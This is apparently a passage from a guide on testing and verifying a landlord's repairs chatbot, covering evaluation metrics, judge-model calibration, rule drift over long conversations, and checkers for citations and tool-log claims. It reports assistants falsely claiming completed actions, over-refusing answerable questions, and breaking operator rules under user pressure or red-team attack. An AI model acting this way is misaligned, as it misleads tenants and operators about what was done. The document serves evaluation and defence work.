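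The customer service cases in *PersonaChatBench* are a useful model for the conversations. In 12 of its 132 cases, the customer misremembers a fact that the records contradict, and in five the right action depends on whether the customer keeps pushing. Each simulated customer has a description, hidden from the assistant, of how they talk and react to a refusal. The conversation ends when the customer stops or the assistant has sent 24 messages. A language model could play the landlord's tenants in the same way.

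The landlord should also split the tests at random, revise the prompt using one half, and save the other half for a final check. Otherwise the prompt may suit the questions used to revise it and few others. In *Position, Role or Label?*, a study of conflicting instructions, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) similarly looked for some of their patterns in half the scenarios and tested them on the rest.

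### The measures

No single score is enough, because a bad prompt can do well on almost any one of them:

| Measure | Calculation | What can score well anyway |
|---|---|---|
| **Supported claims** | Supported claims ÷ all factual claims | An assistant that says very little |
| **Refusal** | Unanswerable questions refused ÷ all unanswerable questions | An assistant that refuses everything |
| **Over-refusal** | Answerable questions refused ÷ all answerable questions | An assistant that answers everything |
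| **False action claims** | Replies with a false action claim ÷ all replies | Any assistant, if few tests ask for an action |
| **All rules kept** | Replies that keep every rule that applies ÷ all replies | An assistant that the landlord tests only on easy questions |

To catch an assistant that says too little, Miao and colleagues also measure how much of the passages' useful content appears in the reply. They give essential facts 70% of the weight and supplementary ones 30%. For the boiler question, the essential fact would be the 24-hour limit. The last measure in the table is usually much lower than the scores for individual rules, as in EnterpriseRAG.

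The landlord has to define false action claims before anyone counts them. *Evaluating LLMs as Agentic Workflow Executors in Real-World Customer Support Skills* (2026) instructs its judge model to count a claim of a completed action as false if no successful tool call supports it. It makes an exception for announcements such as "I'm connecting you with a representative", unless the assistant has a tool for transfers. That may suit a call centre whose system transfers callers automatically, but if the repairs assistant said the same thing, the tenant would be left waiting for someone who isn't coming.

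Tang and colleagues give each reply one label and check for false claims first, so a reply that declines to book a plumber but adds "I've let the office know" counts as a false claim. They always report the failure rate together with the over-refusal rate.

Refusal and over-refusal together determine how far a tenant can trust an answer. Suppose the landlord asks 1,000 questions and the passages lack the answer to 200 of them. The assistant refuses 60% of those 200 and 10% of the other 800:

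| | Assistant answers | Assistant refuses |
|---|---|---|
| **Passages contain the answer** | 720 | 80 |
| **Passages lack the answer** | 80 | 120 |

Even if all 720 answers in the top row are supported, 80 of the 800 answers given (10%) are unsupported. Of the 200 refusals, 80 (40%) are needless.

These shares depend on the mix of questions. If only 50 of the 1,000 questions were unanswerable, about 2% of the same assistant's answers (20 of 875) would be unsupported. A test set contains many hard questions by design, so the landlord should apply the two rates to its best estimate of the mix of questions tenants ask.

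### How many tests are enough

A clean result from a small test proves little. Suppose the assistant makes no false action claims in 300 independent tests. If its true rate were 1%, the chance of such a clean run would be

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05.

The landlord can therefore be about 95% confident that the rate is below 1%. When no test fails, this upper limit is roughly three divided by the number of tests, so 30 clean tests only rule out rates above about 10%. Even at 1%, a landlord that receives 1,000 repair requests a year would leave about ten tenants waiting for a plumber who isn't coming.

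This only works if the tests are independent. Asking 60 questions five times each gives 300 replies, but these are much weaker evidence than replies to 300 different questions. Tang and colleagues allowed for this by resampling whole requests when they calculated their margins of error, so that replies to the same request did not count as separate evidence.

Repeating a question still helps measure how much the model's replies vary by chance. In *IH-Benchmark*, McCauley, Kan and Martin (2026) ran every test five times, and the least consistent model's overall scores had a standard deviation of only 2.5 percentage points.

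### Rules over a long conversation

A low failure rate per reply adds up over a conversation. If the assistant breaks a rule in 1% of its replies, and each reply is independent of the others, the chance of at least one failure in 20 replies is

1 − 0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.18.

Failures probably cluster in a few difficult conversations, which would lower the share of conversations affected. But the failure rate may also rise as a conversation goes on, and studies disagree about how much.

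In *When LLMs Forget What They Believe*, Zhu and Yuan (2026) gave seven models a standing rule, such as answering in exactly three bullet points, and then asked ordinary questions on the same subject. On average, the models both kept the rule and answered the question 90.9% of the time at turn 3 and 90.0% at turn 12. Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 62.4%, much lower than the rest. The other six models also took a longer test of rules on numbers, format and logic, and complied 94.4% of the time at turn 12 and 90.3% at turn 50.

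*SEQUOR* (Canaverde, Alves and colleagues, 2026) reports a much steeper decline in 11 models, ten of them open-weight. Over 50 turns, average accuracy fell by 26% with one rule to follow and by 38% with three. For Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, the best of the 11, the drop was at most 12% with one rule and 25% with three.

The choice of models probably explains much of the difference between the studies. In both, the rule came from the user instead of a system prompt, and many of the rules were about the form of the replies, so neither study directly tests a prompt like the landlord's.

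In 70 of the 79 failures in Zhu and Yuan's main test, the model could still correctly state the rule it had broken. So asking the assistant what its rules are doesn't show whether it will follow them. Restating the rule just before the reply recovered 62% of the lost compliance, which is a good reason for the harness to repeat the main prohibitions after the search results.

A user's insistence may weaken a model's adherence to its instructions more than the length of the conversation does. In *Constraint Adherence Under Iterative Pressure in Multi-Turn LLM Ideation*, Kruthof (2026) had seven models write research proposals within fixed limits. On a scale of 0 to 4, adherence averaged 3.77 after one turn, 3.66 after six turns in which the user only told the model to continue, and 3.45 when the user kept asking for improvements, such as more novelty or another component. Human raters found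 a broken limit in 7.7% of the single-turn proposals and 36.6% of those written under repeated requests for improvement. The effect on a repairs assistant may be smaller, since adding components to a proposal makes it harder to stay within the limits in a way that repeating a request for a plumber does not.

Long conversations can also change how often a model says it doesn't know. Neergaard, Qiu and Chersoni (2026), in *Is Length Really A Liability?*, asked three small, older models yes-or-no questions after up to 20 turns of other conversation. Phi-4-mini answered "I don't know" more often as the conversation grew. When the earlier turns were misleading, Qwen2.5 7B gave that answer less often and was less accurate.

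Some tenants will ask for something the system prompt forbids, usually without knowing it. McCauley and colleagues tested 32 model configurations on single user messages that conflicted with an operator's rule. The models kept the rule 84.6% of the time on average. Among the 12 configurations reported in detail, the rate ranged from 60.4% for Qwen3 235B to 98.3% for GPT 5.4. The models stayed on permitted topics 97.1% of the time but included details the operator required only 68.7% of the time, which matters here because a handbook's exceptions are details of this kind.

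For direct requests, adding an instruction to ignore override attempts to a plain rule raised average compliance from 78.3% to 93.2%. When the prompt also prescribed a refusal, average compliance was 85.0%, but a reply then passed only if it both kept the rule and gave the refusal. On this stricter test, DeepSeek V3.1's score fell from 88.6% to 41.1%. The landlord's prompt also prescribes a sentence, so the landlord should score separately whether the assistant abstained and whether it used the exact words.

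In *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks*, Kariyappa and Suh (2026) tested how models handle requests that conflict with system rules in conversations of different lengths. Models generally broke the rules more often when more harmless conversation came between the rule and the request, though this varied with the model and the kind of rule. The landlord should therefore ask the same test questions at the start of a conversation, after ten harmless exchanges and after twenty, then repeat the tests with an insistent tenant.

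### How far to trust a judge model

A few hundred conversations can contain thousands of replies, which is a lot for a landlord's staff to read. DeepMind had people rate Sparrow's replies, but developers now commonly use judge models.

Ordinary code should do as much of the checking as possible. It can confirm that a section number came from the search, that the telephone number is right and that a tool ran. Laddha and colleagues scored nearly 1.9 million replies with code alone. But code can't easily determine whether a passage supports a sentence, or whether "I'll see what I can do" is a promise.

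Researchers often use a statistic called kappa to measure agreement between a judge model and people. Kappa is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Gurram found values from 0.21 to 0.72, depending on the judge and its instructions.

A judge can get the average score right and still be wrong about many individual replies. In *Unjamming Deferrals* (2026), a study of an assistant that answers students' questions about policies, GPT-5.4 rated the replies 1.67 out of 2 for groundedness on average, and human raters gave them 1.63. But their agreement on individual replies, corrected for chance, was only 0.40 (kappa). Someone who looked only at the averages might trust this judge to pick out the bad replies, which it would often fail to do.

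Human labels are unreliable too. *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues, 2025) compared GPT-4o with trained human assessors on 6,742 pairs of a sentence and its cited passage. On a three-grade scale, GPT-4o and the assessors gave the same grade to 56% of the pairs. GPT-4o was more lenient, finding no support in 18% of the pairs, compared with 35% for the assessors. But another person who reassessed 537 pairs in a study of the disagreements agreed more with GPT-4o (kappa 0.27) than with the original assessors (0.07).

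In a separate batch, the assessors saw GPT-4o's grade before giving their own, and agreement rose to 72%. The grade may have influenced them, so the landlord's staff should label replies before they see the judge model's grade.

Judges seem to do best with narrow questions. Kruthof's human raters found a violation in 30 of 109 proposals. The judge caught only five, though it correctly passed 77 of the other 79. That judge had to compare a long proposal with five to eight limits at once. McCauley and colleagues gave each judge a detailed rubric for a single issue, and the pass-or-fail decisions matched the human labels on all 300 responses they checked. The landlord should therefore ask the judge something like "Does this reply say or imply that the assistant has arranged or will arrange anything?" instead of "Is this a good reply?"

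To calibrate the judge, two members of staff should label a sample of replies independently. Their labels give the judge's detection rate, which is the share of real failures it flags, and its false alarm rate, which is the share of acceptable replies it flags. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, discusses a standard correction, which for failures amounts to

true failure rate = (share flagged − false alarm rate) ÷ (detection rate − false alarm rate).

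Suppose the judge flags 67 of 1,000 replies as false action claims, detects 90% of real ones and wrongly flags 5% of acceptable replies. The corrected rate is (6.7 − 5) ÷ (90 − 5), or 2%, less than a third of the raw 6.7%. This estimate is very sensitive to the false alarm rate. If that rate is really 3%, the corrected rate becomes 4.3%, and if it is 8%, the corrected rate falls below zero. A sample of 200 acceptable replies is too small to distinguish these false alarm rates reliably.

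For rare failures, it is better to read every flagged reply and a random sample of the others. Suppose staff read all 67 flagged replies out of 1,000 and find 18 real failures, then read 200 of the other 933 and find none. The failure rate among those 933 is probably at most 3/200, or 1.5%, which is about 14 replies. The full set of 1,000 then probably contains between 18 and about 32 false action claims.

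Tang and colleagues also took half their labelled sample from replies that their automatic checker had flagged for a promise or a false claim. In that sample, the checker caught 92% of the failures, but 31% of its flags were mistaken. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) describes how to divide human labels among types of response to get a more precise estimate from the same number of labels.

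### When to test again

The landlord should run the whole test set again before switching models. Laddha and colleagues found that when a later message conflicted with a rule at the start of the prompt, every Qwen model followed the later message most of the time, while the two gpt-oss models, when they acted, usually followed the earlier rule. In conflicts between two instructions, at most 2.92% of replies mentioned the conflict or hedged, so the landlord can't expect the assistant to report that something has changed. A provider may also update a model without changing its name, so it is safer to specify a dated version if one is available.

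Changing the model also requires recalibrating the judge. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* argues that a calibration can carry over to different test data if the judge meets a mild assumption, but Fiedler shows that it may not carry over to another model's answers. When Mistral Large judged answers to biology questions, the difference between its detection and false alarm rates was 0.38 for Qwen 2.5 7B's answers but only 0.09 for Gemma 3 12B's, which means it could barely distinguish Gemma's correct answers from its incorrect ones. Using one model's calibration for both can make the worse model look better.

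Giving the assistant new tools changes the right answers to the action requests. Once it can book a plumber, the reply "I can't arrange a visit" should fail the test. The landlord also needs new tests in which the booking tool returns an appointment, an error or only "request received".

New documents change which questions are answerable. If the landlord adds a line about refunds to the handbook, the refund question moves from the near-miss tests to the answerable ones, and someone has to find a new near miss. The landlord should also rerun the questions whose search results now include the new text, since it may contradict a source that used to give a clear answer.

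After changing the prompt's wording, the landlord should run the old and new versions on the same tests and read the replies that differ. The landlord can also use this comparison to find which clauses of the long grounding instruction make no difference.

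## What checks and training add to a prompt

When rewording the prompt no longer reduces failures in testing, the landlord can train the model further or add programs that check the passages or the reply. DeepMind tried both with Sparrow in 2022 and compared the results with those from the prompt alone.

### Sparrow with and without training

Glaese and colleagues counted an answer as supported and plausible if raters found it reasonable, on topic and possibly true, and the evidence convinced them that it was correct. The first column of figures gives this rate for messages that called for a factual answer. The second shows how often the model gave evidence when raters thought it necessary, and the third is the product of the two.

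| Version | Supported and plausible, when it gave evidence | Gave evidence when needed | Supported answers, out of all that needed evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Prompt only, always searches** | 61% | 100% | 61% |
| **Prompt only, chooses whether to search** | 70% | 70% | 49% |
| **Prompt only, best of eight replies** | 71% | 88% | 62% |
| **Reinforcement learning, best of eight replies** | 78% | 84% | 66% |

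The 61% and the 70% can't be compared directly. The version that always searched had to answer from whatever the search returned, even when the results were poor. The version that chose gave no evidence for 30% of the messages that needed it, and its score leaves those out. It may well have skipped the harder ones. Over all the messages that needed evidence, it did worse than the version that always searched, and the best version scored only about five percentage points higher than a prompt with a compulsory search. This count is slightly too harsh, because raters sometimes decided after reading a reply that it hadn't needed evidence.

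Two models picked the best of eight replies. One scored how much people would like each reply, and the other scored how well it followed the rules. Reinforcement learning used the same kinds of scores in further training to make high-scoring replies more likely. Writing eight replies takes extra computation for every message, while reinforcement learning takes extra computation only during training. The rise from 71% to 78% is about twice its standard error, so its true size is uncertain.

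Training didn't always help. DeepMind also fine-tuned a version on dialogues that raters liked, without reinforcement learning. When this version chose whether to search, only 57% of its answers with evidence were supported and plausible.

When people tried to make the fully trained Sparrow break a particular rule, they succeeded in 8% of conversations, less often than with the prompted versions. But it broke the rules against medical advice, legal advice, stereotypes, insults and microaggressions no less often than the prompted versions did. Glaese and colleagues suspect that they had collected too little data on these rules, and that searches often found convincing support for bad medical advice. Training only on people's preferences made rule-breaking more common. A landlord who trained a model on tenants' ratings could have the same problem, since a tenant with a leaking tap would probably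 rate a promise to send a plumber highly.

In a separate check of 200 conversations, some of the researchers looked up the facts themselves. They rated 63% of the prompted model's replies without search as true or mostly true, compared with 82% of Sparrow's. Sparrow had search, training and a choice of eight replies, so the comparison doesn't show how much each contributed.

### Checking the passages before the model answers

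A sufficiency check estimates whether the passages contain the answer before the model writes anything. Chen and colleagues built one, called RINSE, from three small components. One checks whether the passages cover every part of the question, and another looks for text that could be an answer. The third is a small language model that reads the passages together, in case the answer is spread over several. Given a sufficient and an insufficient set of passages, RINSE ranked the sufficient one higher 83.7% of the time, compared with 78.4% for GPT-6 Luna (counting ties as half).

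This is a good result for a check that typically takes 36.5 milliseconds on one graphics processor, but it is less impressive as a gate that decides whether a model may answer. Chen and colleagues used RINSE to screen questions for the 12 models that had often answered from insufficient passages despite an instruction to abstain. The share of these questions that the models answered fell from 63.6% to 51.1%, but the share they answered when the passages were sufficient also fell, from 86.1% to 78.3%. If ten of every hundred questions lack an answer in the passages, the gate prevents about one unsupported answer and blocks about seven answers to questions that the passages cover.

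A landlord would do better to use a low score as a reason to search again, so that a false alarm only briefly delays the tenant's answer. The check works with any model because it reads only the question and the passages. When a search returns nothing, there is nothing to score. After a second empty search, the harness can write "I couldn't find that in the repairs handbook" itself.

### Blocking answers that look poorly supported

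Another kind of gate lets the model answer and then decides whether to release the answer. Hintsanen (2026), in *Hallucination as Output-Boundary Misclassification*, compared such a gate with an instruction to abstain. The gate combined three measures, each from 0 to 1:

support deficit = 1 − (agreement + stability + coverage) ÷ 3

Agreement is the share of three separate replies that give the most common answer. Stability is how similar the reply stays when the question is reworded. Coverage is the share of the reply's main words that appear in the passages. The gate blocked any answer with a deficit above 0.55.

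The test had 50 questions, ten of which the passages answered and ten of which had two sources that disagreed. The model was supposed to abstain on all but the answerable ones. These are the results for GPT-4o-mini:

| | Answered when it should have abstained, out of all 50 | Refused, out of 10 answerable | Answered, out of 10 with conflicting sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Neither** | 19 | 0 | 10 |
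| **Instruction** | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| **Gate** | 10 | 0 | 7 |
| **Both** | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The gate failed on conflicting sources because a model can choose one source's answer and repeat it consistently. For example, if every draft gives the old Saturday opening hours, and those hours appear in a passage, all three measures look good.

Combining the two methods did no better than the instruction alone for GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o, although Hintsanen concludes that they work best together. The combination did help the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo, which abstained on 62 of 100 questions without passages when given only the instruction, and on all 100 when the gate was added. Coverage is always zero when there are no passages, so the formula blocks nearly everything. The harness could get the same result by checking whether the search was empty, whereas this gate needs at least four replies for every question.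 The models are also old. Each group has only ten questions, so the "10%" of answerable questions refused is a single question.

A model's consistency may also reveal little about a private handbook. Chen and colleagues tested four methods that judge the evidence using an answer the model has already generated. On questions about invented news events, the methods ranked sufficient passages higher than insufficient ones only 50.3% to 52.0% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The models were apparently just as confident without the necessary article.

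Any gate can reduce wrong answers by blocking many replies, so the landlord should compare it with blocking the same number at random. Gurram tested a rule-based monitor this way and found that the monitor was no better than blocking at random.

### Checking each sentence of the reply

A support checker compares each sentence of a finished reply with the retrieved passages. *Sentence-Level Context Sensitivity as a Training-Free Detector of Unsupported Content* (Bouke, 2026) compared several checkers on the same sentences. Each checker's score is the chance that it ranks a random unsupported sentence as more likely to be unsupported than a random supported one, so guessing would score 0.5. On a collection of summaries, reports and answers, a judge model with 14 billion parameters scored 0.853. MiniCheck, a smaller model trained to check statements against a text, scored 0.831 with about 1/28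 of the computation.

Bouke's own method needs no trained checker. A small language model calculates how likely a sentence is with the passages in the prompt and again without them:

gap = average of [log P(word | passages) − log P(word | no passages)]

The sentence "The landlord's limit is 24 hours" should become much less likely when section 4.2 is removed, so it has a large gap. The likelihood of an invented sentence about refunds should change little, because no passage supported it. The version of this method that uses the least computation scored 0.717 with about 1/47 of the judge's computation. MiniCheck looks like the better choice for most operators because it is much more accurate and needs only a little more computation.

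All the checkers did worse on a set of mostly medical questions with short answers, where the judge scored 0.714 and MiniCheck 0.647. A repairs assistant also gives short answers, so the landlord can't assume a checker will reach the higher scores and has to test it on the assistant's replies.

Suppose that 10 of every 100 answers are unsupported, and that a checker catches 80% of these and wrongly flags 5% of the rest:

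| | Flagged | Passed |
|---|---|---|
| **10 unsupported answers** | 8 | 2 |
| **90 supported answers** | 4.5 | 85.5 |

Of the 87.5 answers that pass, 2 are unsupported, so the checker has reduced the rate of unsupported answers from 10% to about 2.3%. It has also wrongly flagged 4.5 good answers. If a better prompt left only 2 of the 100 answers unsupported to begin with, the checker would flag 1.6 of those and 4.9 good ones, so three-quarters of its flags would be false alarms.

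Bouke warns against using such a checker as a silent filter, because it can suppress correct statements, and recommends having a person review what it flags. But a tenant with no hot water at ten in the evening can't wait for a review. The harness could instead send the reply back to the model once, with the doubtful sentence marked, and refer the tenant to the repairs office if the new version also fails the check. Staff could read the flagged replies the next morning.

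Like the judges in FACTS Grounding, a support checker also passes a reply that faithfully copies an error in the handbook.

### Citations that return the exact text

The prompt asks the model to name a section, but some providers can return the exact text that supports each statement. Anthropic's *Citations* describes a feature in which the interface divides a document into sentences and Claude marks which ones support each part of its reply. The interface then extracts the cited words from the document and returns them with their location. Anthropic says the citations are "guaranteed to contain valid pointers" to the documents, so the model can't invent a quotation. The feature makes the prompt slightly longer, but the quoted text isn't billed as output.

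Anthropic doesn't allow citations together with its structured output format, which would be the obvious way to make the model fill in a required "answer" or "abstain" field. A landlord who wants both citations and an explicit choice to answer or abstain would have to ask for the choice in plain text or in a separate request.

A model restricted to exact quotations can still quote the wrong passage. Yeginbergen, Wührl and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Evidence Grounding via Structured Inline Citation Generation*, tested this with two small models. In one version, a program restricted each next word in a quotation so that the model could write only text that appeared in the document. They scored the overlap between the quotations and the correct evidence, with 100 for a perfect match. The restriction raised Qwen3-8B's score from 12.8 to 55.1 on general questions, but only from 6.2 to 17.4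 on medical questions. The models were much better at finding the right document than the right sentence in it.

Larger products also misplace citations. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) reports that a substantial share of claims in AI search assistants were supported by a different cited page from the one beside the claim, or by a search result the assistant hadn't cited.

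An operator therefore needs one check that the quotation exists and another that it supports the claim. *Actions with Receipts* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that keeps these checks separate. It records the claim, the exact words cited, the version of the source and the steps that produced the answer, and then a second component judges whether the quotation supports the claim. That component wrongly accepted 7.3% of unsupported claim-quotation pairs in the main test and 9.4% with kinds of failure that were new to it. Recording the version would help a landlord find out whether a tenant received the old opening hours or the new ones.

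### Comparing claimed actions with the tool log

False action claims are easier to check than facts from the handbook, because the harness can record exactly which tools it ran. *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Basu, 2026) describes a system in which the harness creates a signed record of every call. The model has to label each claim in its reply with the record that supports it, and a program compares the two. Basu tested this on 1,800 invented cases, two-thirds of which contained a planted error. The program caught 94.2% of references to calls that never happened and 91.3% of false statements that a search had found nothing. It wrongly flagged 4% of the clean cases and took about 12 milliseconds. Basu reports an overall detection rate of 91%, but the rates for the six error types, which were equally common, average only 87%. Planted errors are also likely to be tidier than real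 ones.

In *Epistemic Guard* (Maxwell, 2026), a small classifier looks for sentences that report a completed action, and a program then searches the log for a successful call of the right kind with the right target. This method doesn't depend on the model's own labels. On 250 test replies, it caught 96.7% of the unsupported claims and wrongly flagged 10.2% of the acceptable replies. Without the log, the classifier wrongly flagged 27.3%.

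The results were worse on 60 new replies from models using live tools. The program caught 25 of 26 false claims but also flagged 13 of the 34 acceptable replies. In six of those cases it didn't recognise the name of a tool, and in seven it flagged honest reports that an attempt had failed. Flagging honest reports would be a serious fault in a booking system, since a tenant needs to hear "I tried to book a plumber, but it didn't go through" after an error. Maxwell, who founded the company behind the tool, argues that a false alarm only means one more attempt at the reply. The check itself is fast, taking 9 to 18 milliseconds on an ordinary processor.

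Both systems are better suited to claims that something has happened than to promises. "Someone will ring you this afternoon" doesn't report a completed action, so Maxwell's classifier would probably let it through. The present repairs assistant has no tool except search, so the landlord can use a judge model with one narrow question instead of a log.

Once the landlord adds a booking tool, the check has to include the details of each call. *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) describes an agent that reported a search in Montreal when its call had specified Ashburn. An assistant could similarly tell a tenant that the plumber is coming on Tuesday after booking the visit for Thursday. *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (2026) sensibly divides the checking between a program and a model. The program checks whether a tool ran and what arguments it received, and accepts a claim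 on that basis only if the claim states exactly the fact tested. The model checks whether the evidence supports claims that need interpretation. Checking the log can't show that a tool itself returned false information, such as a confirmation for a visit that the office never scheduled.

Checking what the assistant says about an action doesn't prevent the action. The landlord can make it impossible for the assistant to cancel repairs, whatever a tenant types, by not supplying a tool for it, whereas a model that has the tool might use it even if the prompt forbids it. But withholding the tool doesn't stop the model from saying that it has cancelled a repair, as the models without tools in Lee's study showed. The landlord should withhold any tool it doesn't want the assistant to use, and still include the capability statement. If the landlord does want the assistant to use a tool, such as one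 for booking, the harness can ask the tenant to confirm the time before running the call.

### Training on grounded examples

Fine-tuning adjusts the model itself, so the operator doesn't have to put every example in the prompt. In *CoffeQA*, Kehelella and Dutta (2026) trained small models to imitate a larger one on questions that came with a passage. They paired each real passage with a copy edited just enough to support a different answer. These copies resemble the altered examples that made GPT-3.5 rely less on its memory.

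With 32 pairs, the method raised T5's exact-match score on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, by 8.77 percentage points over training on real passages alone. T5 is an older family of small models. The study measured only correct answers, so it doesn't show that such a model would decline to answer when the passage lacks the answer.

Developers can also train a model to abstain, but Chen and colleagues see several problems with this. If training rewards correct answers and penalises wrong ones, a model may learn to answer when it has memorised the fact and abstain when it hasn't, whatever the passages contain. That would work badly for a landlord, because the model has memorised almost none of the landlord's rules. Later training for another purpose can weaken the model's tendency to abstain, and an operator has to repeat the abstention training for every new model. If a provider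 offers fine-tuning only through its interface, the operator can supply examples but can't change what the training rewards.

For a landlord with a few hundred flats, fine-tuning is hard to justify unless the landlord needs a small model to keep costs down and that model keeps failing the tests. In that case, the training examples should teach the model how to use a passage rather than what the handbook says, because the landlord's rules will change. Some examples should include passages with altered time limits, and others should include passages that don't contain the answer.
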